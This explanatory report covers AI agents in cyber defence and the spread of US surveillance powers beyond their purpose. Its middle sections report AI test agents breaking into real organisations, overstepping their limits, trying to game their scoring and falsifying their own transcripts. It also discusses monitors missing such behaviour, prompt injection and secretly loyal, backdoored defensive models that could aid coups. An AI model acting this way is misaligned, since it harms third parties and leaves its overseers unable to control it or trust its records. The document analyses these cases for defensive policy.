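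Buyers therefore can't rely much on a vendor's low figure for *p* without the details of the test. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Buyers should at least ask whether the testers could revise their text after each failure, and whether the agent had the tools and permissions it would have in use.

Designers can also limit what a successful prompt injection can do. Suppose one model reads a suspicious email but can return only "malicious", "harmless" or "unsure", and a separate program decides what to do with the answer. Hidden instructions in the email may still produce the wrong label, but they cannot make the model delete a mailbox. The drawback is that the program never receives the odd details that a good investigator would follow up.

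### Agents that exceed their instructions

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems. The agents that Anthropic and METR examined were taking tests of offensive skill and had not been deployed to defend anything.

Anthropic reported the first of its cases on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve secret information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They were also running without the cyber misuse safeguards in Anthropic's released products. A wider search found a fourth incident and no others as serious.

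Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models' reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were reckless, because they continued even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

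One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Defensive agents could easily make the same mistake. A hospital's agent may be able to reach a supplier's server, or even hold a password for it, without any right to change the server.

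OpenAI's incident was much larger. METR, an independent evaluator, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its test agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

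The agents also studied how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This percentage is approximate because its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Still, a hospital cannot meaningfully audit an agent that can edit the only record of its actions.

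Anthropic thinks the behaviour it saw is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to attack anything. The company has an interest in believing this about its own product, but there is a decent argument for it. The behaviour tended to occur when an agent had no legitimate way to finish its task, and most defensive jobs, such as checking whether an email is malicious, can be finished within the rules.

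Some defensive tasks cannot be completed within the limits of what an agent is permitted to do. An agent may have orders to stop an intrusion coming from somebody else's computer, or to restore records whose backup is gone. Average failure rates are a poor guide to these situations. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was one, so the percentages may not carry over to real networks. However, an intruder who understood this weakness could try to create the conditions that trigger it.

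Some security experts think people are drawing much larger conclusions than the incidents support. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, so they could not copy themselves and run on ordinary machines. This is reassuring about runaway models, but an agent in a broad-authority defence could do damage without escaping, because its owner has already connected it to thousands of machines.

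The incidents are better evidence that boundaries need technical enforcement. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions described a boundary that the network did not enforce. A hospital that wants its agent to leave the drug pumps alone should therefore give it no credentials for them, as well as telling it to keep away.

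A second AI watching the first helps, though not always. In Anthropic's tests on the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. This looks a lot like prompt injection, although nobody wrote the text to deceive the monitor.

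### How much should an agent do without approval?

The first argument for full autonomy is that people can take an hour to decide to disconnect a system, while an intruder may need only minutes. The number of decisions strengthens the case. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, or more than twelve people on eight-hour shifts, and Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage of security staff at nearly four million. If the hospital assigns only two people to the job, they will approve the actions with little scrutiny.

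In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi compared a planning agent with human experts and concluded that a well-designed agent can greatly speed up the decisions of people leading defensive operations. But he thinks people have to work alongside it because the operating environment is so complex.

The first argument for limiting the agent's authority is that it may act on false alarms. Real attacks are rare, so even a very accurate agent can be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of them hostile. An agent that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless events will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

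Whether it should act on such an alarm depends on what it proposes to do. Let *P* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is, and *F* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting at once is better if *P* × *L* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *F*, which is the same as

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If wrongly isolating a nurse's laptop costs £50 in lost time and waiting during a real attack costs £50,000, the agent should act when the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. A 9% chance is well above that. For the server that controls the drug pumps, a false action might cost as much as a delay. The threshold would then be 50%, so at 9% the agent should call somebody. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the hospital should set the agent's autonomy separately for each action.

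The formula's weakness is that it treats each action on its own. Isolating 5,000 laptops closes the hospital, even though isolating any one of them is only a nuisance. An attacker might cause this by making harmless laptops look infected. An agent that may isolate laptops without asking therefore needs an hourly limit, as Intune's wipe command did. Several agents with modest permissions may also be able to do together what none could do alone.

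GAO's assessment presents 16 policy options without recommending any of them. One is to require human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI initiates. This fits the calculation above if "consequential" covers large numbers of small actions. Another is to keep autonomous and nondeterministic AI out of consequential functions until it has been certified. Nondeterministic AI, which includes generative AI, may respond differently to the same input. Certifiers need a standard to test against, and without accepted evaluation criteria, certification could take a very long time, during which attacks would continue.

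The 95% confirmation rate in the European code reviews implies that about four of the 88 potential flaws were false alarms, which waste some of a maintainer's time. An agent that isolates machines looks for much rarer events, and its mistakes do more harm, so the code review rate is not enough to decide how far to trust an agent with the power to act.

A hospital can measure the agent's error rate on its own network by having it propose actions for a few months without carrying them out, while staff record which would have done harm. GAO's menu includes such checks before and during deployment, but they need a lot of data. After 1,000 proposals with no harmful ones, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At 2,000 actions a day, that could still mean up to about six harmful actions daily.

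The nondeterminism that GAO describes also makes staged rollout less useful. Unlike CrowdStrike's faulty file, an agent might behave well throughout the first stage and make a rare, serious mistake a month later. If the vendor then replaces the underlying model, the hospital's earlier measurements may no longer apply, so the hospital should test the agent again before restoring its authority to act.

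The hospital also needs a way to manage without the agent, because the model may go offline or staff may have to switch it off after a bad decision. GAO suggests a fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures prepared in advance. Former CISA official Matt Hartman told Johnson that controls on agents will always reduce capability and speed to some degree. A fallback also takes staff time, since people who have let an agent isolate laptops for two years will need regular practice at doing it themselves.

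## Do defensive surveillance powers stay within their original purpose?

Any defensive system that monitors many networks collects a great deal of information about the people who use them, and some of it will interest officials whose work is unrelated to cyber attacks. If they start using it, this is mandate creep, the use of a power for purposes other than those that justified granting it. Stopping people from finding new uses for information they already hold is harder than limiting a security agent's access, as a hospital does when it withholds the passwords to its drug pumps.

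The United States has an unusually full public record of how surveillance powers spread beyond their original purpose. Congress expanded these powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and courts, inspectors and leakers have since revealed a lot about how agencies used them. The powers spread for four reasons. Lawyers interpreted a statute more broadly than most readers would have expected. Agencies reused data they had collected for other purposes. New uses required so few resources that officials had no reason to hold back. And secrecy kept outsiders from objecting until a new use was routine.

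### Telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved. From 2006 the records had to be relevant to an investigation. That year the court accepted the government's argument that phone companies' records of all their customers' calls were relevant because terrorists' calls were presumably among them. The National Security Agency (NSA) then collected the records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

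This is the clearest case of legal reinterpretation. If an entire collection of records counts as relevant because it may contain a relevant record, it is hard to think of a large collection that would not count.

The court restricted how the NSA could search the records. Analysts had to start from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, and in 2012 they started from fewer than 300 numbers. But they could follow the calls outwards for three steps. If everyone calls 100 people and no two people call the same person, a single starting number leads to 100 people, then 10,000, then a million.

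The NSA's software didn't comply with even this restriction. In January 2009 the government told the court that the system had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard. The court tightened its supervision, but its orders were secret too. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders.

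The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the programme the following January. According to Just Security, it concluded that the programme lacked "a viable legal foundation" and had shown only limited value. The Board found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. According to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), all members agreed that the programme had not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots, and a majority thought it illegal.

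Free Government Information lists separate dissents by two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. Brand argued that one cannot judge such a programme only by whether it has already foiled an attack. This is fair, since a fire extinguisher may be worth having even if the house has never burned. But anyone who defends a programme this way needs another measure of its value, and the government had seven years of daily collection in which to find one.

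Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular search term. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of the records it had received under the new system, because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It soon stopped using the system, and the expanded power that authorized it expired in March 2020.

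### Searching Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had a more specific justification. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) explains that by 2008, many terrorists and other intelligence targets abroad were using internet services based in the United States. Congress wanted to let agencies get these targets' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each foreigner.

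The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how Section 702 surveillance works. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. If the surveillance court approves, the agencies can collect for up to a year. They choose the targets themselves and direct companies to hand over the targets' communications. The targets must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad.

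Surveillance of a target also collects messages from Americans who write to that target. The FBI can then search its share of this data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. This reuse of data already collected has caused most of the problems.

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch. Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search.

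A simple inequality helps to explain why anyone would run such a search. Let *p* be the chance that a search finds something useful, *B* the value of the result to the investigator and *c* the cost in staff time. The search looks worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose a useful result is worth $10,000 to an investigator. If each search required a court application costing $1,000, the chance of finding one would have to exceed 10% for the search to be worthwhile. If typing a name costs $1, the chance only has to exceed one in 10,000, and searching 19,000 names in a batch lowers the cost per name further. This calculation leaves out the harm to the person whose messages turn up, because the investigator doesn't bear it.

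The FBI started to change its systems and rules before Congress acted, and the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made several of the changes compulsory. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists them in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). FBI systems must leave Section 702 data out of a search unless the user chooses to include it. Before searching the data for information about an American, staff must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to address a threat of death or serious injury or to meet a legal duty to preserve or disclose evidence.

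These rules raise *c* in the inequality. If the paperwork takes $50 of staff time, *p* must exceed 0.5%, fifty times the earlier threshold.

The FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The table gives the later figures. In the table, the FBI's reporting years run from December to November, and the other agencies are the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.

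| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Other agencies' search terms for Americans | Foreign targets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

The FBI's total fell by 94% in three years. It had already fallen by more than half from its 2022 level before the 2024 law passed, so the law can't explain the whole decline. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to individual caution. It describes the 2025 increase as slight, though it was 34%.

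These counts could be too low or too high. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. But the FBI's method can also inflate the count. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50, and it ran nearly half of its 2025 searches in batches. Even so, it would take a great many unrecorded searches to offset a fall of more than 110,000.

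The programme grew even as the FBI searched it less. The number of foreign targets rose by 30% in two years, and the other agencies doubled their search terms for Americans in 2024. The reform law widened the programme's purpose by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it let the government make demands of more kinds of company. In February 2025 the court refused the first application to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April. The court's review improved the safeguards, but Congress had already decided that the programme could cover drug trafficking.

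### The case for Section 702

The Oversight Board that condemned the phone records programme reported on Section 702 later in 2014 and found little legally wrong with it. According to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*, the Board also considered it a strong and effective counterterrorism tool. This praise deserves some weight because the Board had just shown it was willing to call a programme useless, but the report came years before the documented abuses of 2020 to 2022.

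Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of renewal, acknowledges the FBI's "poor record of compliance" and credits the 2024 law with more than 50 reforms. His position has some support in the official statistics, which show that in 2023, 2024 and 2025 the FBI's criminal division opened no investigations based on Section 702 material into Americans who posed no threat to national security. This is evidence against the fear that a foreign intelligence programme would become a general tool for policing Americans.

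The FBI made at least 786 of its 2025 searches mainly to protect the American it was searching for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to other agencies on request that year, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and ODNI traces the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. A cyber defender cannot warn a victim without learning who the victim is, so a rise in this number does not necessarily indicate misuse.

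*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites NPR for the government's claim that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702 information. That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is little evidence of the value of searching those messages without a warrant for information about Americans, which is what most of the dispute is about.

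CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully owns, just as an investigator looking into tax fraud needs no warrant to get the suspect's tax return from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The surveillance court has sided with this view four times. But tax returns are a weak example, because federal law generally requires investigators to get a judge's order before they see a return if the suspected crime has nothing to do with tax. Congress evidently thought that lawfully possessing information for one purpose did not settle whether officials could use it for another.

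The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 ruling in which a federal district court sided with the critics. The court held that the government needs a warrant for each search for an American unless an established exception applies. No court had reached that conclusion before, and the case is on appeal.

### Warrants for secret searches

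A delayed-notice warrant lets agents search a house in secret and tell the owner later. Section 213 of the Patriot Act wrote this practice into federal law. Officials presented it as part of the fight against terrorism. But Rosenberg (2005), testifying for the Justice Department, also told Congress that the Patriot Act had not created these warrants and that investigators had long used them against other crimes.

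At first agents used the section sparingly. The Department of Justice (2005) counted 155 uses by the end of January 2005, all approved by judges. Of these, 108 came in the last 22 months, or about 59 a year. The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests for new warrants in fiscal 2023, nearly 300 times the earlier annual rate. The comparison is rough because prosecutors supplied the early figures and judges the later ones, but no plausible difference in counting would explain most of the growth.

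Few delayed-notice search warrants concern terrorism. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* covers 10,183 requests from fiscal 2012, including requests to extend the delay. Drugs accounted for 82% of them and terrorism for about 0.6% (58 requests). The next year, the shares were 84% and 0.5%, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) analysis reported by VICE News. Among new warrants alone, the drug share fell only slightly, from 77% in 2012 to 72% in 2023.

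EFF thinks the use of sneak-and-peek warrants outside terrorism cases is mandate creep, because supporters had said they needed the power to protect the country against terrorism. The Justice Department can reply that nobody exceeded the statute, which covers any federal crime. Both are right, because agents followed a law that was broader than the public argument for it. The ACLU's *How USA PATRIOT Act Expands Law Enforcement Sneak and Peek Warrants* had warned that the bill would apply in any kind of criminal case, so anybody who read the bill closely could have predicted the result.

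Requiring a judge's approval did little to prevent this. Judges denied only 73 of the 16,987 requests in 2023. That doesn't prove they were careless, because agents may bring only strong cases. But even a careful judge decides only whether each application meets the legal test, and has no say over whether most of these warrants should concern drugs. Congress can decide that, and it has received annual figures since fiscal 2007 and left the power in place.

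### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices where state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies. States and cities set them up with federal support after 2001, largely because agencies had failed to combine what they knew before the September 11 attacks. Many soon broadened their mission from counterterrorism to "all crimes, all hazards", which included drugs, gangs and natural disasters.

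In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* after a two-year inquiry. Its staff examined 13 months of intelligence reports that federal employees at the centres had sent to the Department of Homeland Security. Only 94 (24%) of the 386 unclassified reports the department had published had any connection to terrorism. The department had cancelled another 188 drafts, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have violated the rules on collecting information about Americans. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

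The department could not tell the investigators exactly how much it had spent on the centres since 2003. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, too wide a range to judge whether the centres were worth the money.

Homeland Security called the inquiry out of date and misleading, and Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the parent committee, also defended the centres. The department objected that the inquiry's staff had ignored the information flowing from Washington to local police. This objection has merit, because a centre could be useless as a source of national intelligence and still help a city's police chief. But the federal money had been justified by a different purpose. A centre with a permanent staff and little local terrorism to investigate also has an obvious reason to look for other work, since using the same analysts for drug cases costs almost nothing extra.

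The cancelled drafts are evidence that internal review partly worked. The Senate's criticism led the department to revise its reporting rules, but the centres kept their broad missions.

### What happened when Section 702 expired?

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, until April 2026. An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a power, because they need a majority to renew it. In April, Congress put off the decision on a longer renewal, and Public Law 119-87 moved the expiry date to 12 June.

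Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June, for the first time in its history, after supporters failed to win enough votes in either chamber to extend it. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote on 5 June. Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026) adds that Congress was also in a dispute over who should temporarily oversee the intelligence agencies.

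The collection continued because the transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly issued a one-year approval in March, so companies still have to comply. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

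The government also has other ways to fill the gap. On 6 June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, asked the administration to identify targets it might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising the surveillance instead. Such an order might not cover the same messages, but it would not need a vote in Congress.

In November the administration asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Himes and Senator Mark Warner were among the Democrats pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate, and asked that searches for Americans require a warrant. As of 18 November,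 negotiators had not decided whether to include the section in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### Merging the government's databases

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate "information silos". It directed agencies to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to share and consolidate data across the government. It also called for access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse.

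Sharing data between agencies can reduce improper payments. The Treasury had recently gained access to the Social Security Administration's full list of dead people, and in the first five months it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments. But this required only one connection between two agencies, for one kind of check.

Merging agencies' databases makes many uses possible beyond the original purpose. Ten databases form 45 pairs, and analysts can use each pair to answer questions they couldn't answer from either database alone. In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires written agreements for many comparisons of records between agencies, so each of these takes some effort and leaves a record. Once the records are in one place, a new comparison may need only a query.

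Immigration enforcement soon became an important use. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people it was looking for. ICE later asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. Many of them had presumably given the IRS those addresses to pay tax. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the IRS had violated taxpayer confidentiality law and blocked further sharing, though the litigation continued.

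Supporters of sharing tax records with ICE can say that immigration law is as binding as tax law and that one agency should not hide an offender's address from another. But people give the tax service accurate information partly because they believe the promise about how officials will use it. If they stop believing that promise, the tax service loses revenue and its records become less useful to everybody, including ICE.

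The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the reuse of data less strictly than the tax law does. It generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without that person's consent, even to another agency. But it allows disclosure for a "routine use", and the agency can add a routine use by publishing a notice, as long as the use is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The agency itself is the first to judge whether a new use is compatible.

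### Which limits held?

Technical limits worked well when they controlled what data an agency received. The FBI gets Section 702 data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025, and it cannot search the other agencies' collections. A careless FBI search can reach only a small part of what the government holds. Leaving the records with the phone companies had a similar effect. Rules about how to search a complete collection were weaker because software could break them every day without anyone intending it, as the NSA's alert list showed.

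How well legal limits held depended on their wording. Officials interpreted "relevant" to cover everyone's calls, and a warrant power that applied to any crime was used mostly in drug cases. The tax confidentiality law and the ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime each prohibit a specific use, which makes them harder to reinterpret. Even so, enforcing the tax law took a lawsuit.

Expiry dates gave critics of surveillance bargaining power, and the 2024 reforms came in a renewal bill. But supporters used the same bill to extend the programme to drugs. The 2026 lapse also shows how easily a short expiry date becomes a longer one. A hospital that limits an outside agency's access to one year should make sure the agency's password stops working the day the year ends.

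Outside audits may have done the most to reveal misuse, but they depended on someone being able to publish the findings. The surveillance court knew about the NSA's alert list in 2009, but bulk collection continued until after the leak. Audits of the FBI's searches were introduced alongside a new default setting, written reasons and supervisor approval, so the yearly totals don't show how much each contributed.

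An auditor also needs protection from the people it audits. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum.

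## Who gains power from controlling a shared defence?

An FBI analyst needed only a login to search for 19,000 campaign donors. Someone who controls a defence used by thousands of organisations has another source of power, because those organisations would be worse off without it.

Suppose attacks would cost an undefended hospital £10 million a year, and a shared defence reduces this to £1 million. Let *A* be the hospital's yearly cost under its best alternative and *B* its losses under the shared defence. The most that the controller can demand in return for protection is

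*A* − *B*.

The controller's power depends as much on how bad the alternatives are as on how good the defence is. If a rival product would leave the hospital with costs of £1.5 million, including the product's price, the controller can demand £500,000. With no rival, it can demand £9 million. The controller might also want something other than money. A company might ask for patient records to train its next model, and a minister might want the hospital's director to stop criticising the government.

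### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some dangers might be so great that people would accept a defence with no alternative. The best-known argument for this is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

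His main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anybody could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would rediscover it. It would be almost impossible to confiscate all the world's glass and metal, so somebody would soon destroy a city.

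The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

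1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

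Bostrom thinks changing people's motives enough would be very hard, which leaves policing and governance. Policing deals with individuals who might build the bomb, and governance deals with states that gain by striking first or that refuse to police their own citizens.

To show how intensive the policing might be, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It carries cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the tag sends the video to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that this broad-authority defensive system for the physical world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

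He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and checking staff backgrounds.

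The case for watching everybody depends heavily on how many people would commit mass destruction even if certain of being caught, and nobody has measured that number. Bostrom finds it plausible that it is more than one person in a million. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. At one in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop about 99.99% of them to keep the expected number of destroyed cities below one. At one in a billion, there would be only eight, and stopping 90% would be enough.

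Surveillance of everyone is most attractive when nobody can fix the thing under attack, so the argument also applies only partly to computer networks. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. There may never be such a technology for nuclear bombs, but a software maker can fix a flaw and stop the attack that used it.

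### Could the defence entrench whoever runs it?

Bostrom himself acknowledges that better surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid some of this risk, but a surveillance system takes years to build, and there might be only days or hours of warning before a black ball. One option is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to switch on the full system.

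He replies that designers could divide control so that the system operates only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official receives only the information the task requires. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the alternative is devastation.

Dividing control is the most promising of the three replies, though whoever can update the software may be able to remove the division. The second is less convincing, because a government that panics later will inherit whatever its careful predecessor built. The third depends on how many people would cause destruction if they could, and no one has measured that number.

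A smaller defence can also entrench the people who control it, even if nobody planned this. If a government has used a national cyber defence to read its opponents' email, losing an election to them means handing over the defence and possibly evidence of the spying, so each misuse gives the government another reason to stay in office.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more abrupt route to power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy, in three main ways.

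Office-holders could gain power by replacing people with AI that is loyal only to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey, and some of them may refuse. Suppose the interior ministry employs 1,000 analysts to run its email defence, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing an order to spy on journalists. At least one almost certainly will. If AI does the analysts' work under 20 supervisors, the chance falls to about 18%. This calculation overstates the chance that human staff will refuse or expose the order, because it assumes that they decide independently. The NSA, for example, collected phone records in bulk for seven years before Snowden leaked the programme. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders might be a better check than frightened employees, but Forethought doubts that developers can easily specify what it should do when the law is unclear or the authorities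 disagree.

Capturing a shared cyber defence would probably help a coup but not be enough for one, because the defence can lock accounts and cut communications but cannot occupy a parliament. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A captured defence could help plotters do this by disconnecting units loyal to the government when they most needed to coordinate.

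The plotters could also use an AI system with a secret loyalty, which would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. A defensive model could help that person without attacking anything, by reporting every intruder except those who used a particular file name. It would look like an excellent defence until that person used the name. To detect the loyalty beforehand, testers would have to guess the name or find traces of it inside the model.

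Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, though it expected AI that automates AI research to make this easier. A hospital could also have a second supplier's model examine the same logs, so that an intruder would have to fool both models.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and rising costs may reduce the number of companies at the frontier. A few people could then find flaws in many systems that no one else could find or fix. This mechanism bears most directly on cyber defence, because flaws that a model finds for repair can also be used for attack. But the advantage has to be large and lasting, because rivals catch up and plotters can't use flaws that have been fixed.

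All three mechanisms require AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, and the two that involve loyalty also require governments or armies to have deployed it widely. In hacking, at least, AI has since come much closer to the required level. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a few organisations in June 2026, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

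Forethought recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, protect them even against senior executives, and share their capabilities with several independent parties. It wants governments to increase oversight of AI projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. No one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

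Buying from several suppliers works best against secret loyalties, because a company can corrupt only its own product. It also gives a hospital better alternatives, which lowers *A*, so each supplier can demand less. But it does little against a head of state who orders every supplier to build the same obedience into its product. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. However, it thinks that technically enforced limits and outside oversight would be harder to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they don't see an opportunity.

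Sharing capabilities is riskier, because every organisation that receives a powerful hacking model could misuse it or lose it to theft. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not willing to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

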